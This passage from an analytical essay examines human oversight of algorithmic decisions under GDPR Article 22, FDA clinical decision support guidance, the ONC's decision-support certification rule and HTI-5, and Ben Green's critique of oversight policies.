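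How much a bank relies on an automated system is a poor guide to whether its decisions are accurate. The ruling could even encourage a bank to add arbitrary overrides to look independent, which would make its decisions worse. A better way to assess human intervention, though Article 22 does not require it, would be to have a second employee reconsider a sample of contested refusals without seeing the first employee's answer. If the two often disagreed, the result of human intervention would depend partly on which employee handled the case.

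### The FDA's test of independent review

In US medical-device law, the clinician's ability to disagree helps determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains that decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions set by Congress:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
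- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is intended to let her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Breast-screening AI fails the first condition, however well radiologists can check its results. Drug-interaction warnings can meet all four. Software that advises patients directly fails the third. A product that fails a condition can still be sold, but the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval first.

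To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language what data the software needs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and which patients the test data covered. The software should also point out problems with each patient's data, such as missing or unexpected data. Such a warning would have helped with Allegheny County's false zeros. The FDA also wants developers to put the most relevant facts first, because a clinician with too much to read may check nothing.

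The doctor also needs time. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition. For example, a tool that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can avoid device regulation. A tool that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends an antidote cannot, partly because the doctor has to act quickly.

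The January revision moved this time limit from the third condition to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". An FDA official said in a March briefing, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software predicting a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails the condition, but that not all software predicting harm within 24 hours fails it.

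The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives only one recommendation. Such software fails the third condition because it gives a specific instruction instead of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

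This policy spares doctors lists of bad alternatives included only to satisfy a regulator. Its weakness is that someone has to decide that no other option is appropriate, and doctors may need to see the alternatives to notice if that judgment is wrong. The FDA expects doctors to review the recommendation, but a single answer gives them less to compare it with.

The fourth condition is mainly about what the developer intends and explains, not whether clinicians catch bad advice. The nonbinding guidance says developers may need to test usability "in some cases". At the briefing, the FDA official had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would be enough, but the agency may ask for testing information if it doubts that a product qualifies.

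The developer could give clinicians both right and wrong recommendations, each with the full explanation, and count how many of each they reject. If clinicians accepted most of the wrong ones, they would be relying on the software despite having everything they needed to review it. This is a realistic worry, because the doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts could read those drafts in full.

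### Who may change the warnings in a US health record

The FDA's guidance covers the software's design but not which hospital employees may turn a warning off. A rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems, comes closer to addressing that. Hospitals and doctors who treat Medicare patients can lose money if they don't use certified systems.

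Under the rule, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), a warning or recommendation is a "decision support intervention". The rule covers evidence-based interventions, such as a reminder taken from a clinical guideline, and predictive ones, which use models trained on data. According to the ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a certified system must let "a limited set of identified users" configure the interventions based on a user's role. This could allow different settings for each specialty, which Erasmus MC's software lacked.

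The same limited set of users must be able to activate interventions. The ONC's *Decision support* explains that the system does not have to offer these powers to everyone, so the rule gives an individual doctor no right to change her own warnings. The ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) says that the developer's customers decide whether to restrict features such as editing the information behind an intervention. Under a separate certification requirement, the severity level of drug-interaction checks must be adjustable, but only by identified users or administrators.

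The rule also requires systems to let users respond to an evidence-based intervention and to let identified users export the responses. The exported data include the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. A hospital can use these data to calculate override rates by warning and department, then find out why, for example, surgeons reject a warning that internists accept.

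But nobody is required to do that analysis. The feedback requirement also does not cover predictive interventions, although a model's mistakes can be harder to see than an error in a written guideline. A hospital that wants the same data on its predictive models must ask the vendor for it.

A new ONC regulation, HTI-5, removes other parts of the rule, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The agency published HTI-5 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. It drops the requirement that systems support "source attributes", facts about where an intervention came from and how its developer built and tested it. It also drops the requirement that developers of predictive interventions manage the risks of those interventions, but keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based interventions.

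The ONC's reason was that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the source attributes. This is a fair objection to putting a long technical form in front of a busy doctor, but a weaker reason for removing the information altogether, because the people who choose and configure the software could use it even if doctors never opened it. For example, a hospital committee deciding whether to activate a sepsis model would want to know which patients the developer had tested it on. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the ONC to leave the decision-support rule unchanged.

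Under HTI-5, developers also no longer have to test finished functions on users and report the results. They only have to attest that they meet the requirement for safety-enhanced design. Hospitals will still be able to configure warnings, but they may have less information for choosing the settings.

Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the ONC is working on its next rule, HTI-6, which could bring larger changes.

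### Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green challenged the idea behind such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement.

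Green made two objections. First, research suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect. They often fail to notice bad advice, and their overrides can make decisions less accurate or less fair. Second, the policies make the problem worse by making flawed algorithms look safe. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official may take the blame for a system that she did not choose and could not reliably correct.

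He proposed that the burden of proof should fall on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal and approve or reject it.

The second objection clearly applies to the FDA's test, although Green was writing about government algorithms. If a developer explains the software's recommendations well enough, the software can avoid review as a device, because the law assumes that clinicians will check the recommendations. If clinicians don't, neither they nor the regulator will have checked the advice. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar risk, because adding a human decision-maker can remove the protection that applies to automated decisions.

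This objection applies less to the AI Act. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to handle the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider cannot lawfully sell a badly tested system just because someone can switch it off. But this leaves the overseer with the risks that the design did not remove, which may be the hardest to notice.

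Green's first objection is right about many existing arrangements but too broad as a claim about people in general. Radiologists in the German screening study found 204 cancers after an alert made them look again, and they rejected more than 1,000 other alerts. Allegheny County's staff caught many scores that were too low. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Green and claims that there is "no evidence that it actually works", which these cases contradict. The radiologists and county staff had a specific question to answer and the information to answer it. The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands had no stake in the outcome, and no prompt made the danger stand out. The evidence therefore supports Green's demand for proof better than it supports giving up on oversight.

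*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that a human overseer may be there to give reasons, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility, as well as to catch errors. It urges lawmakers to say which of these roles they intend and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. The argument is a good defence of human oversight where the law openly assigns such a role, for instance to a judge. It does not justify a rule intended to ensure safety, because an approver who misses most dangerous errors does not make a system safe, even if they treat people with respect.

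Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or biased, and proposes institutional safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms for overseers, and a duty to justify their decisions. These safeguards need testing too, because two people who share a mistaken belief can still confirm each other's errors. But they show that a legislator can act on Green's criticism without removing people from the process.

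The strongest practical objection to Green's proposal is that gathering evidence takes time and money. A small agency may see too few serious errors to measure how often its staff catch them. It could instead plant errors in training cases, and about 100 of them would let it estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Many organisations could afford this, but staff who know they are in training may be more or less careful than usual.

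The law would still need a rule for what to do with the result. If a caseworker catches 40% of the errors made by a tool that schedules home visits, the agency may reasonably keep the tool and correct the remaining mistakes later. The same catch rate would be much harder to accept in a bail court, where an uncaught error can keep in jail someone who should be free.
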